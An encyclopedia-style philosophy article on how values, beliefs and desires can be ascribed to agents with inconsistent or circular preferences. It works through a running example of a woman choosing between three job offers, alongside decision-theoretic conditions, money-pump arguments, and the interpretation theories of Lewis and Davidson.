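# Attributing values to agents whose beliefs and preferences are inconsistent

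## What a value ordering is and how attitudes come to conflict

A value ordering is a ranking of outcomes from better to worse that someone ascribes to an agent to describe what the agent values. An agent is anything able to deliberate and act, which in most of the literature means a single human being. Economists ascribe value orderings to explain what people buy, and philosophers of mind do so when they ask what it is to have beliefs and desires. Decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires should be consistent with one another when an agent chooses, mostly deals with agents whose attitudes already fit one ordering. Actual people often choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, believe things that cannot all be true, and want what they wish they did not want. Philosophers and economists still disagree about whether such a person has a single ranking and how anyone could find it.

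Suppose Nora has three job offers, from a hospital, a school and a bank. A friend asks her to choose between each pair of offers ten times. She chooses the hospital over the school 9 times, the school over the bank 7 times, and the bank over the hospital 6 times. She expects night work at the hospital when she compares it with the bank, but not when she compares it with the school. She wishes she wanted the school job most, then the hospital, then the bank. She has also spent trial days at all three places, and her enjoyment out of 10 was 7 at the bank, 6 at the school and 5 at the hospital.

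| Pair | What she mostly chooses | What she wishes she preferred | What she enjoyed more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital or school | Hospital (9 of 10) | School | School |
| School or bank | School (7 of 10) | School | Bank |
| Bank or hospital | Bank (6 of 10) | Hospital | Bank |

No two of these columns match. Her most consistent choice, the hospital over the school, is the one that conflicts with both her wish and her enjoyment.

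### Preference, desire and valuing

An agent has a preference when it favours one option over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. The evaluation is subjective because it belongs to somebody, and comparative because it always concerns two things, whereas a person can believe or intend a single thing.

Writers disagree about what the favouring consists in. Many economists take a preference to be just a pattern in what someone chooses, a view called revealed preference theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take it to be a judgement that explains the choices. One reason to favour the judgement view is that people have preferences between things they never get to choose between, such as which prize their lottery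 ticket will win. If preferences are patterns of choice, the first column of the table is Nora's preferences, but if they are judgements, it is only fallible evidence of them, because people also choose by mistake or because of a false belief.

Desire is harder to define. A person who wants tea tends to make some, feels an urge for it if she has to wait, and is pleased when it comes. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, lists three views on which effect is essential to desire: that desires lead to action, that pleasure is their essence, or that they open a person to learning from reward. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes a kind of account that defines desire by its role, alongside belief, in producing action. On such an account, Nora's thirty choices are the obvious evidence of her desires. If pleasure is the essence of desire, her trial days are at least as good evidence.

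Some desires rest on other desires together with beliefs. A person may want fluoride toothpaste only because she wants to avoid cavities and believes that fluoride prevents them. If she loses that belief, she may well lose interest in the toothpaste. Her desire for the toothpaste is derived, while a basic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. Because derived desires depend on both what an agent wants and what she believes, anyone who wants to know what she values has to identify the basic desires behind them.

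Valuing is narrower than desiring. A smoker who wants the next cigarette may wish she didn't, and it would be odd to say that she values smoking. Philosophers call her wish a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have. Valuing something is, roughly, wanting it in a way one endorses, or judging it worth wanting. This definition is vague, and much of the disagreement about how to find an agent's value ordering is about how to make it more precise.

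An agent's values are distinct from both her welfare and her choices. Barrett points out in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* that a parent may want a child to win an award for the child's sake. The award can then rank high in the parent's value ordering without making the parent's own life go better. A forecaster can give a 60% chance that Nora will next choose the bank over the hospital without saying anything about what she values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people's preferences extend to the welfare of others, to justice and to their commitments, and gives this as a reason to doubt that one notion of preference could be tied closely to both welfare and choice.

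### What it takes for an ordering to exist

Write X ≿ Y when the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. She strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y, when X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not. She is indifferent, written X ∼ Y, when both hold. Three conditions on these rankings do most of the work in decision theory:

- Completeness: for any X and Y, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. The agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. Rankings carry over along a chain.
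- Independence: if X ≿ Y, then for any Z and any probability p, a lottery giving X with probability p and otherwise Z is ranked at least as high as a lottery giving Y with probability p and otherwise Z. In symbols, {pX, (1−p)Z} ≿ {pY, (1−p)Z}. Adding the same chance of the same third thing to both sides leaves the order alone.

A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome so that u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X ≿ Y. For a finite set of options such a function exists if and only if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Nora's usual choices, taken as strict preferences, give hospital ≻ school, school ≻ bank and bank ≻ hospital. Suppose some u represented them. Then

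u(hospital) > u(school) > u(bank) > u(hospital),

so u(hospital) would be greater than itself, which no number is. The argument uses no particular numbers, so no cleverer choice of them will help. Nor can she write the jobs in a plain list, since whichever she puts at the top, there is another she prefers to it. Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, draws the practical consequence: an agent who looks over the whole set for an option that nothing beats will find none, and her preferences give her no guidance.

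Philosophers dispute both conditions. People arguably need not be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. A common weaker requirement, which goes back to Richard Jeffrey, allows gaps in an agent's rankings so long as she could fill them without breaking the other conditions. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have challenged transitivity by arguing that betterness itself may be circular. Their argument uses a series of pains that begins with a month of torture, where each later pain is slightly milder and much longer than the one before. Every step seems to make things worse, yet the series ends with many years of a mosquito bite, which is surely better than the torture. Handfield thinks the weakest part of this argument is the claim that every step is worse, and suggests that some of the pains are incomparable. If Temkin and Rachels were right,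 circular preferences would not have to be a mistake, but there would still be no ordering to ascribe to someone who had them.

An ordering of sure outcomes leaves open how large the gaps are, and lotteries are the usual way to measure them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the example of a traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. She turns out to be indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability. Set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. The lottery then has expected utility

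1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4,

and so u(Bangkok) = 3/4. The end points are arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok comes out at 4, still three quarters of the way up. Because the scale is arbitrary in this way, the numbers also do not allow a comparison of one person's utility with another's.

This method presupposes independence, and many people's preferences break it. In a version of a puzzle due to the economist Maurice Allais, a hundred tickets go into a draw. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. For an agent who maximises expected utility, that preference means

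0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0).

Many of the same people prefer a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500 to one in which 34 tickets pay $2,400, where every other ticket pays nothing. That preference implies the reverse inequality. These people can still rank the four lotteries, but no utility function has expected values that reproduce their ranking. Many of them also see nothing wrong with their preferences, so it is at least contentious to call a violation of independence irrational.

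### The money pump

The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump. Suppose Nora's usual choices express strict preferences, and she holds the hospital offer. A dealer offers to swap it for the bank offer for a small fee, and she pays because she prefers the bank. She then pays a second fee to swap the bank for the school, and a third to swap the school for the hospital. She has paid three fees to end up with the offer she started with, and her preferences give her no reason to stop.

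Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, grants that an agent who knows which offers are coming can escape this version by refusing a trade. Nora can see that if she took the school, she would then pay to return to the hospital. Taking the school therefore amounts to taking the hospital less some money. She prefers the bank to that, so she trades for the bank and stops. Gustafsson responds by rearranging the offers. The dealer first offers to go away for a small fee and leave her with the hospital. If she refuses, he will offer the school in exchange for the hospital, and if she refuses again, the bank in exchange for the hospital. She would accept the last offer, so the middle offer is in effect a choice between the school and the bank, and she would take the school. The opening offer is therefore a choice between the hospital less a fee and the school. She prefers the hospital even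 with the fee, so she pays to keep what she already had.

A stubborn agent could resolve at the outset to turn down every offer. Gustafsson replies that by the time of the last offer, her past resolution gives her no reason to pass up a job she prefers, and that if she escapes by changing her preferences, she has conceded the argument. The first reply is weaker, because many people do care about sticking to a plan. Even a successful money pump proves only that Nora's three preferences cannot all be rational together, not which of them to drop.

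### Conflicts, and things that look like conflicts

A preference cycle can arise when a different feature stands out in each comparison. A buyer might compare one pair of cars on speed, the next on safety and the last on looks. Davies (2007), in *Decision Behavior*, describes a 1969 experiment in which Amos Tversky found intransitive choices between college applicants.

The wording of a choice can produce conflicting preferences between just two options. An encyclopaedia article, also titled *Decision Theory*, uses the term "frame invariance" for the principle that the evaluation of an act should not depend on how someone describes its consequences. Suppose a person receives $300 and then chooses between another $100 for sure and a coin toss for $200 or nothing. In a second case, the person receives $500 and then chooses between giving back $100 for sure and a coin toss to give back $200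 or nothing. Both are choices between a certain $400 and an even chance of $300 or $500. Someone who takes the sure sum when it is presented as a gain, but the coin toss when the sure sum is presented as a loss, has preferred each option to the other.

Conflicts over time are subtler. A person may prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, and also prefer two apples in 51 days to one in 50 days. On the standard economic model, the value of a good t days away is its present value divided by (1+r)^t, where r is a fixed discount rate. If v₁ and v₂ are the present values of one apple and two, her first preference requires v₁ > v₂/(1+r) and her second requires v₁ < v₂/(1+r). Both inequalities cannot hold, so the model does not fit her preferences, though one with a discount rate that declines with delay can. Today her preferences contain no cycle, and one ordering covers all four prospects. But on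 day 50, if her attitude to delay has not changed, she will want the single apple at once, reversing her earlier ranking of the same two outcomes.

Beliefs conflict when no single assignment of probabilities fits them all. The simplest case is believing both a claim and its negation. If Nora holds both of her expectations about night work at once, she contradicts herself. If her expectation changes with the pair of offers she is comparing, she may never contradict herself at any one moment, but no single probability of night work fits all her comparisons. This might fully explain her circular preferences. The hospital job with nights and the hospital job without them might also be two different options, which a finer description would separate.

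Finally, people sometimes want what they judge to be worse. *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2018) sets out a requirement called enkrasia, under which anyone who believes she ought to do something intends to do it. Weak-willed people violate it. Nora's wish to have different preferences is easy to read as a sign of weak will, since she thinks the school is the better job but takes the hospital job anyway. But people can also wish for different preferences for other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Elijah Millgram's story of a car salesman who makes himself like the useless extras he sells because liking them is good for business, even though he does not think they are worth wanting.

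Someone who wavers between two options may be indifferent rather than inconsistent. If an indifferent person tosses a coin for each of ten choices between the bank and the hospital, she has about a 38 per cent chance of picking the bank six or more times. Nora's choices of the bank over the hospital, the last link in her circle, are therefore weak evidence of a preference. But her preferences would still be inconsistent if she were indifferent between the two. If she prefers the hospital to the school and the school to the bank, transitivity requires her to prefer the hospital to the bank, and indifference violates that requirement just as preferring the bank does.

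An agent may also find two options incomparable, which means that she ranks neither above the other and does not rank them equal. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, discusses Ruth Chang's case of a person who prefers neither a legal career to a philosophical one nor the reverse. If the lawyer's salary rises by $1,000, she prefers the better-paid legal career to the original one but still does not prefer it to philosophy. Had she been indifferent between the original two careers, the extra money should have made her prefer law, so they seem incomparable for her. Raleigh objects that this inference assumes transitivity. Someone who assumes completeness can conclude from the same answers that she is indifferent and that her preferences are intransitive. The test therefore cannot settle by itself which of the two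 conditions has failed. If completeness has failed, even Nora can be given a consistent partial ranking, with the hospital above the school and the bank comparable with neither. But her choosing the school over the bank seven times out of ten must then be read as no preference at all.

A change of mind is also different from a conflict between attitudes. Someone who tires of one brand of mustard and comes to prefer another has one ranking before the change and another after, and each may be consistent. Someone who comes to believe that fluoride does nothing for teeth may switch toothpaste without changing her basic desires. We can recognize a change of mind because the person's answers shift at a particular time. Nora's expectation about night work shifts with the comparison she is making, so a change of mind does not explain it.

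Dietrich and colleagues argue, from three theorems, that reasoning need not remove real conflicts between attitudes. They understand reasoning as forming new attitudes from attitudes one already has. This can bring an agent to satisfy requirements of the form "if you have these attitudes, have this further one", but not requirements that forbid a combination of attitudes. Nora can reason from hospital over school, and school over bank, to hospital over bank. But she still prefers the bank to the hospital, so she now prefers each to the other and has to give up one of these preferences. Her wish favours keeping the hospital on top, while her enjoyment favours the bank, as do her choices, by six to four. Which preference she ought to give up seems to depend on what she values, and that is what we are trying to determine.

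## Working out beliefs and values from conduct and evidence

To work out what Nora values, we can watch what she does and find out what she has seen and heard. In *Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) asked how far such facts settle what a person believes and wants. He imagined that we know everything physical about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what his body is made of, and how he would have moved in other circumstances. We know nothing about his mind or language. The problem of radical interpretation is to work out from the physical facts what Karl believes and desires and what his sentences mean.

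No real interpreter has this much information. Lewis imagined an all-knowing interpreter to ask which facts make it true that Karl has one belief or desire and not another. He assumed that the physical facts settle this as far as anything does, so two people who are physically identical, history included, cannot differ in what they want. On this assumption, if all the physical facts leave open whether Nora wants the bank job more than the hospital job, there is no fact about which she wants more.

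### Why one choice has many explanations

Take Nora's choice of the bank over the hospital. Suppose she is unsure only about whether the hospital job involves night work, and she chooses whatever has the higher expected utility. Very different pairs of belief and desire then lead to the same choice:

| Nora's attitudes | Probability of night work | Utility of hospital without nights | Utility of hospital with nights | Expected utility of hospital | Utility of bank |
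|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes nights and expects them | 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Dislikes nights, doubts there are any, and is very keen on the bank | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Likes nights and doubts there are any | 0.2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

In the first row, the hospital's expected utility is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, less than the bank's 5. The third row reverses both her desire and her belief about nights, and the changes cancel out.

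Watching Nora make more choices helps to a limited extent. A friend could offer her the hospital job with a promise of no nights. She would take it over the bank if either of the first two rows were right, and refuse it if the third were. But the offer tests her desires only if she believes the promise. An interpreter can't infer her desires from her choices without assuming something about her beliefs, or infer her beliefs without assuming something about her desires.

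### Rationalisation and charity

Lewis proposed six principles for solving the problem. He drew them from common sense, which he thought contains a rough theory of persons that defines what beliefs and desires are. Karl has beliefs and desires only if something about him more or less conforms to that theory. Four of the principles deal wholly or partly with Karl's language. Under one of them, for example, he should want not to shout his word for a lion unless one is present. The other two, rationalisation and charity, are the main constraints on which beliefs and desires to attribute to him.

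Rationalisation connects attitudes with behaviour. The interpreter lists the things Karl's body might do at a given moment, and ascribes beliefs and desires under which what it actually does has the highest expected utility. Behaviour here means bare movement, so the data include the path Karl's fingers take, but the interpreter has to work out that he is signing a cheque. All three rows of the table satisfy this principle equally well.

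The principle of charity connects Karl's attitudes with the life he has led. Its crudest version would have us ascribe our own beliefs and desires to him wherever we can. Lewis thought it more charitable to allow for the different evidence Karl has had. His version requires a common inductive method, a way of getting from evidence to beliefs, that would lead roughly to our beliefs from our evidence and roughly to Karl's beliefs from his. It also requires a common set of basic values that would produce roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires given his. If everyone Karl trusted had told him that fluoride is a poison, we should ascribe that false belief to him, along with an aversion to fluoride toothpaste and the ordinary desire for healthy teeth.

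The word "roughly" matters because upbringing can also change a person's inductive method and basic values. In Lewis's example, Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel. One objection is that charity judges Karl by our standards. Lewis replied that we could hardly go by an opinion we do not hold.

We can use charity to choose between the rows of the table. If nothing in Nora's life would explain her liking night shifts, and we don't like them ourselves, the third row is a poor interpretation. If a nurse has told her that new staff work nights, the first row is better than the second. Lewis preferred to settle all of Karl's beliefs and desires this way, treating his speech as just more behaviour, and only then to work out what his words mean.

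Sometimes no interpretation satisfies every principle. Lewis gave the example of a compulsive thief with confused desires. We could make sense of the thefts by ascribing a strong desire for things the thief never uses, or we could ascribe more ordinary desires and leave the thefts unexplained. Different ways of balancing the principles give different compromises, and Lewis accepted that the thief's desires may therefore be indeterminate. But he did not believe that two different interpretations could both satisfy every principle perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles. He gave no argument for this conviction, and it does not help with agents like the thief, for whom no perfect interpretation exists.

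### Fit and humanity

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis gave a simplified but more exact account. An interpretation now consists of a probability function P and a utility function U, both defined over possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. P represents how the agent would form beliefs in response to any evidence, and U represents her basic values. After evidence e, her beliefs are P(· | e), the probabilities that remain once she rules out every world in which e is false. The expected utility of an act a is then

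EU(a) = Σ P(w | e and a) × U(w),

where the sum runs over all worlds w. P and U fit the agent if, for every possible e, the evidence would put her in a state that leads her to do something with the highest expected utility.

The phrase "every possible e" is the important change from the 1974 principle of rationalisation, which concerned what Karl does. Fit also depends on what he would do after evidence he never receives. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023), a detailed defence of Lewis, gives the example of a fear of clowns. Karl may have this fear because he would run from red noses and silly shoes, even if he never sees a clown.

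These dispositions can distinguish all three rows of Nora's table. If she learned for certain that the hospital job had no nights, she would switch to the hospital on the first two rows and stay with the bank on the third. Weaker evidence distinguishes the first two. Suppose she hears a hint that is three times as likely if the job has no nights as if it does. On the first row, her probability of night work falls from 0.8 to about 0.57, which raises the hospital's expected utility to about 4.3, still below the bank's 5, so she stays with the bank. On the second, her probability falls from 0.2 to about 0.08, which raises the hospital's expected utility to about 9.2, above the bank's 9, so she switches.

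Even so, Lewis proved that fit cannot do the whole job. Call two worlds equivalent if the agent has the same evidence and behaves in the same way in both. Suppose two such worlds differ only in the fate of some distant strangers Nora will never hear about. A sensible interpretation might give probability 0.3 and utility 10 to the world where the strangers thrive, and probability 0.1 and utility −2 to the world where they suffer. Together these worlds contribute

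0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × (−2) = 2.8

to her expected utilities. Now swap the numbers, so that the world of suffering gets probability 0.3 and utility 10. The total probability is still 0.4 and the contribution is still 2.8. No evidence she could receive would tell the two worlds apart, and she acts identically in both, so the swap makes no difference to which acts come out best. The new interpretation fits as well as the old one, but it portrays her as hoping that the strangers suffer and thinking that they probably do.

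Lewis excluded such interpretations with principles of humanity, which favour attitudes that we would find reasonable in someone who had lived the agent's life. These principles limit which basic desires are intelligible and include a presumption against strangely gerrymandered ones. Lewis's example is a desire to live long unless one was born on a Monday, in which case the desire is to live for an even number of weeks.

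These presumptions can give way to evidence. Lewis discusses "quaddition", an operation that matches addition for small numbers but gives the answer 5 once a number passes some bound. A person doing sums intends to add, even if nothing in her brain or past behaviour rules out quadding, because adding is more natural to intend. She could still intend to quadd, but she would have to do something to show it, such as explicitly deciding to quadd. On Elliott's reading, fit comes first, and the principle of humanity is mainly used to choose among interpretations that fit equally well.

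### Interpreting a kind of creature

By 1983 Lewis had also decided that interpreting Karl on his own was a mistake. In postscripts to the 1974 paper, Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, explains why by comparing Karl to a mass-produced calculator. In calculators of this model, a certain hardware state amounts to having the number 6099241494 in register 17, because of what that state normally does. If one calculator is defective and the state does something else in it, we would still say that the calculator has that number in register 17 when it is in that state.

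Lewis thought the same could be true of a person. Karl might believe he is a fool and want to be famous even though nobody would ascribe these attitudes from studying Karl alone. He would have them because he is in the physical states that count as this belief and this desire in people generally. The interpreter therefore looks for a scheme that assigns attitudes to physical states, and chooses the one that best fits Karl's whole kind, including what its members would do in other circumstances. The interpreter then uses it to infer Karl's attitudes from the states he is in.

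This change came from Lewis's view that beliefs and desires are inner states that cause behaviour, so they cannot just be patterns in the behaviour. In his 1994 essay *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis advises caution in reading the 1974 paper, partly because it was too individualistic. According to Elliott, the idea was not entirely new to Lewis. His first publication, in 1966, had already discussed a totally paralysed person who is in pain without any of the usual effects of pain.

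This lets an interpreter say that an atypical person wants something she never pursues. If Nora is in a state that leads most people to choose the school, she might want the school most, even though she chooses the hospital over it nine times out of ten. The thief, too, might have more definite desires than his thefts suggest.

This correction works only if such cases are exceptional, because the normal effects of a state are what make it the desire it is. It also requires people to share the relevant states. Lewis conceded that human brains might differ so much that Karl's kind contains only Karl and the ways he might have been, in which case the correction would make little difference. The approach also does not remove inconsistencies that are typical of people. Someone whose choices change with the wording of the options is behaving much as others do, so comparing her with them will not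 reveal an underlying consistent ordering.

### Starting from preferences between sentences

Donald Davidson at first approached the problem through language, starting from the sentences a speaker holds true. Lewis objected in 1974 that this neglected behaviour other than speech as evidence of belief. Two later essays, "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action" (1980) and "Expressing Evaluations" (1984), both in *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson 2004), start instead from an agent's preference for one sentence to be true rather than another. This partly meets Lewis's objection, since preferences are closely tied to action.

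Davidson brings in language because experimenters usually describe options to their subjects in words and assume they know what those words mean to the subjects. His interpreter does not assume this, and can tell that the agent prefers one sentence to be true over another without yet knowing what either sentence means. Preferring is already a mental attitude, so Davidson, unlike Lewis, does not start from purely physical facts.

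The first problem is to separate belief from desire. In Davidson's example, a climber wants a view of the next valley. One mountain is easy to climb but may not give the view, while a second is harder but certain to give it. Suppose the value she places on climbing the harder mountain is halfway between the values she places on climbing the easy one with the view and without it. She will then climb the easy mountain if she thinks it more likely than not to give the view. Someone who knew her values could therefore learn something about her beliefs from her choice, but the interpreter starts out knowing neither.

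The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey had shown how to recover both from choices between gambles, starting with an event that the agent thinks as likely to happen as not. Davidson could not use this method directly, because an interpreter who does not understand a sentence cannot tell that it describes a gamble. He turned to Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which the desirability of a sentence is roughly how welcome it would be to learn that it is true. A tautology, such as "it will snow or it won't", is no news at all, so its desirability is 0. Since the tautology covers both the case where s is true and the case where it is false,

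prob(s) × des(s) + prob(not s) × des(not s) = 0.

Because the two probabilities add up to 1, it follows that

prob(s) = 1 / (1 − des(s)/des(not s)).

Davidson compares "There is no nuclear war tomorrow" with "I find a quarter in the street tomorrow". A person may find these equally desirable, yet dread the first being false far more than the second. If both sentences have desirability 1 and a war has desirability −999, the formula gives the absence of war a probability of 0.999. If failing to find a quarter has desirability −1/999, the probability of finding one is 0.001.

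The interpreter can apply the formula only after recognising "not", which is already part of the agent's language. Davidson's solution uses the fact that a sentence and its negation cannot both be more desirable than a tautology, or both less desirable. The interpreter picks an expression that joins two sentences and tests whether it means "not both". If it does, joining a sentence to itself gives its negation, and a certain longer combination is always a tautology. The interpreter therefore checks whether the agent's preferences among these sentences ever break the rule. Davidson argues that no other meaning will pass this test, provided that the truth of the joined sentence depends only on the truth of its parts. "And", "or" and "if" can all be defined from "not both".

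Once the interpreter has identified these words, he can work out the probability and desirability of every sentence. He then uses patterns of inference to tell which words are names, predicates, or words like "all" and "some". Finally, he looks at what causes the agent's beliefs. If she gives a sentence a high probability when, and only when, it is raining near her, the sentence probably means that it is raining. Its links to other sentences provide more evidence, since a belief that something is pattering on the roof should make her more confident of rain.

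Davidson did not think that anyone learns to understand other people in this way. He wanted to show that an interpreter could work out an agent's beliefs, desires and meanings together from the agent's preferences between uninterpreted sentences. At each step the interpreter has to assume that the agent is largely consistent and shares many of the interpreter's own beliefs and values. Davidson thought this form of charity was unavoidable, though how strong it should be is disputed.

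### Interpreting Nora

Suppose Nora's preferences between "I take the hospital job", "I take the school job" and "I take the bank job" are circular, like her usual choices. No desirabilities can represent her preferences among these sentences, so the formula for probability has no inputs. In "What Thought Requires", another essay in the same book, Davidson says that if "longer than" failed to be transitive in a single case, the whole theory of measuring length would be false. If preference were exactly like length, this one circle would mean that none of Nora's beliefs or desires could be measured.

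But Davidson also treats rationality as a matter of degree. The less rational an agent is, the less definitely we can describe her attitudes and where she has gone wrong. An interpreter could reasonably set aside the three job sentences and apply the method to the rest of Nora's preferences, if those are consistent. He might learn a great deal about her, but he would still have no ranking of the three jobs, and Davidson offers no rule for choosing one.

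An interpreter following Lewis would first ask whether Nora's evidence changes between choices. Suppose the hospital is worth 10 to her without nights and 2 with them, the school 6 and the bank 4. If she thinks nights are 25 per cent likely when she compares the hospital with the school, the hospital's expected utility is 8, and she chooses it. She also chooses the school over the bank. If the bank's recruiter then convinces her that nights are 90 per cent likely, the hospital's expected utility drops to 2.8, and she chooses the bank over the hospital. Her values stay the same, and one P and one U fit all three choices.

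However, an agent who updates her beliefs in the way Lewis describes does not forget what she has learned. The next time Nora compared the hospital with the school, she would still expect night work there and would choose the school. So if her friend mixed up the order of the thirty choices, this explanation would work only if she kept receiving new evidence that cancelled the old. The interpreter could instead attribute to her the odd belief that each mention of the bank is a sign of night work at the hospital, and each mention of the school a sign that there is none. That belief would make her choices rational, but principles of humanity count against attributing it to her unless something in her life has given her reason to hold it.

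Lewis did not require an interpretation to make Nora perfectly rational, so she can have a value ordering that she sometimes acts against. The difficulty is that there are several candidates. Of the six ways to rank three jobs, three reverse only one of her usual choices:

- hospital, school, bank, which reverses her choice of the bank over the hospital
- school, bank, hospital, which reverses her choice of the hospital over the school
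- bank, hospital, school, which reverses her choice of the school over the bank

Lewis held that if the best interpretations tie and conflict, the agent's attitudes are indeterminate wherever the interpretations conflict. He suggested that we can describe such a person by ascribing only the attitudes that all the tied interpretations share or, more daringly, every attitude that any of them includes. If these three orderings tie, neither method gives Nora a value ordering. The orderings have no comparison in common, so the first method leaves her with no definite preference between any two jobs, and the second has her preferring each job to both of the others.

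The three orderings may not tie. Nora chose the hospital over the school nine times out of ten, and an interpreter might count that heavily enough to reject the second ordering. The other two share only the ranking of the hospital above the school. Principles of humanity might then favour the ordering with the bank on top, because she enjoyed her trial day there most, but Lewis did not say how much weight this should have.

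### Objections to Lewis

Many critics have read Lewis as holding that the correct interpretation makes an agent as rational as possible. Elliott calls this reading a myth and says it is crucial to arguments against Lewis by Anandi Hattiangadi, and by Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek. Elliott distinguishes ideal rationality from the near-enough rationality that common sense expects of people, and argues that Lewis's theory requires only the second. If the best interpretation always made the agent as rational as possible, it would be impossible to over-rationalise anyone, yet Lewis warned against doing so. He had in mind interpretations like the one on which Nora has a peculiar theory about the bank.

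Elliott supports this reading with passages from Lewis's papers and letters over several decades, and his case on this point is strong. He also grants that the 1974 paper, which states rationalisation in terms of maximum expected utility, encouraged some of the misunderstandings.

According to Elliott, Hattiangadi presented Lewis's theory in 2019 as a vote among three criteria for ranking interpretations: how well Karl's beliefs match his evidence, how well his attitudes explain his behaviour, and how natural the contents of those attitudes are. The correct interpretation is the best compromise between the three. Elliott objects that the first two criteria cover only the evidence Karl has had and the choices he makes. They leave out what he would do after different evidence, so his fear of clowns would not count until he met one. Elliott does not object to voting itself, as long as the criteria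 are fit and humanity, with fit taking priority.

Another objection is that the theory is circular. Karl's expectations can affect what he sees, and his beliefs about what he can do can affect which options he is choosing between. Hattiangadi and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that Lewis's interpreter therefore needs facts about Karl's mind before starting. Elliott replies that the interpreter can work out experiences, options, beliefs and desires together, since each constrains the others.

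Robert Williams poses a hard case for this reply, in which an agent is always certain that she can do only what she actually does. Whatever she does is then the best option she believes she has, so rationalisation alone can never rule out interpreting an agent this way. Elliott answers that nobody with reasonable starting beliefs and a normal life would come to believe this. The answer is plausible for ordinary people, but it means that even deciding what an agent's options are depends partly on assumptions about what is reasonable.

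Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also took Lewis to rely on a representation theorem, a proof that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, some probability and utility functions represent them. On their reading, the interpreter reads preferences off choices and then uses the theorem to derive beliefs and desires. The second step would fail for an agent with circular preferences. Elliott denies that Lewis needed either step. The theorems assume more than decision theory requires, and in more realistic conditions several pairs of functions often represent the same preferences. Lewis therefore needed evidence and humanity as well.

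Elliott's argument against the first step bears on Nora's choices. Karl is cycling along a two-lane path when he sees another cyclist coming towards him in his lane. His first choice is to change lanes, his second is to carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and his last is to stop. If Karl discovers that he cannot change lanes, he may suspect that the other cyclist can't either, and stop. His choice from the shorter list follows from this new belief, so it does not reveal his original preference for carrying on over stopping. Nora made all her choices from lists of two, so her circle may partly reflect what she inferred about the jobs from each list.

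This still leaves the case where she learned nothing from the lists and chose in a circle anyway. Lewis never said exactly how close to the common-sense theory an agent's states must come, or how to choose between several imperfect interpretations. Elliott thinks Lewis would have considered the search for a precise answer fruitless, partly because the common-sense theory is accurate enough in most actual cases that the choice rarely matters. That is less reassuring if circular choices and framing effects are common, because many people would then have several imperfect interpretations and no perfect one.

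## How much rationality an interpreter should presume

When Nora's choices form a circle, an interpreter can keep looking for beliefs and desires that would make them consistent, or accept that her preferences conflict. How long to keep looking depends on how rational the interpreter should presume her to be. Lewis used the principle of charity as one constraint among several. Other philosophers have given it a larger role, and their versions range from a warning against hasty judgement to a ban on ever calling anyone irrational.

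### From Caesar to whole minds

Neil Wilson named the principle of charity in 1959 and used it mainly to work out whom a speaker means by a name. In his example, Charles says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to a certain Latin construction, and was married to Boadicea. Wilson's rule is to pick the individual who makes the most of these statements true. That is Julius Caesar, who fits all but the last, rather than Boadicea's real husband, who fits only that one. So Charles means Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage.

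W. V. Quine applied charity to translation in *Word and Object* (1960). He thought that if a translation has foreigners asserting obvious falsehoods, the translation is more likely to be wrong than the foreigners. He was strictest about logic. A translator identifies the word for "not" by finding that people who accept a short sentence reject it once the word is added. If the same people then seem to accept both a sentence and its negation, the translator should doubt that the word means "not".

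Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, warns that Wilson's principle of charity differs significantly from later ones. Davidson extended charity to beliefs, desires and meanings at once. His version has two parts, as Ludwig explains in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*. An interpreter should find an agent largely rational (the principle of coherence) and her beliefs about her surroundings largely true (the principle of correspondence). Coherence matters most for an agent like Nora, since even someone with mostly false beliefs can have consistent preferences.

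Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity as an alternative in 1973. An interpreter who follows it assumes that the agent's beliefs and desires are connected to one another and to the world much as the interpreter's own are. To adapt an example of Grandy's, suppose Nora sees a woman standing at the bank's stall at a careers fair and says, "The bank's recruiter used to be a teacher." The woman is a caterer who has never taught. The real recruiter, whom Nora has never seen or heard of, did once teach. An interpreter who only tries to attribute as many true beliefs as possible would credit Nora with a true belief about the recruiter. An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity would attribute to her a false belief about the caterer, because anyone in her place might make that mistake.

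The same difference arises with inconsistent preferences, such as taking a sure sum when it is worded as a gain but gambling when it is worded as a loss. An interpreter who maximises consistency has to look for a hidden difference between the two offers, while one who follows Grandy can accept the inconsistency if she would be inclined to choose the same way.

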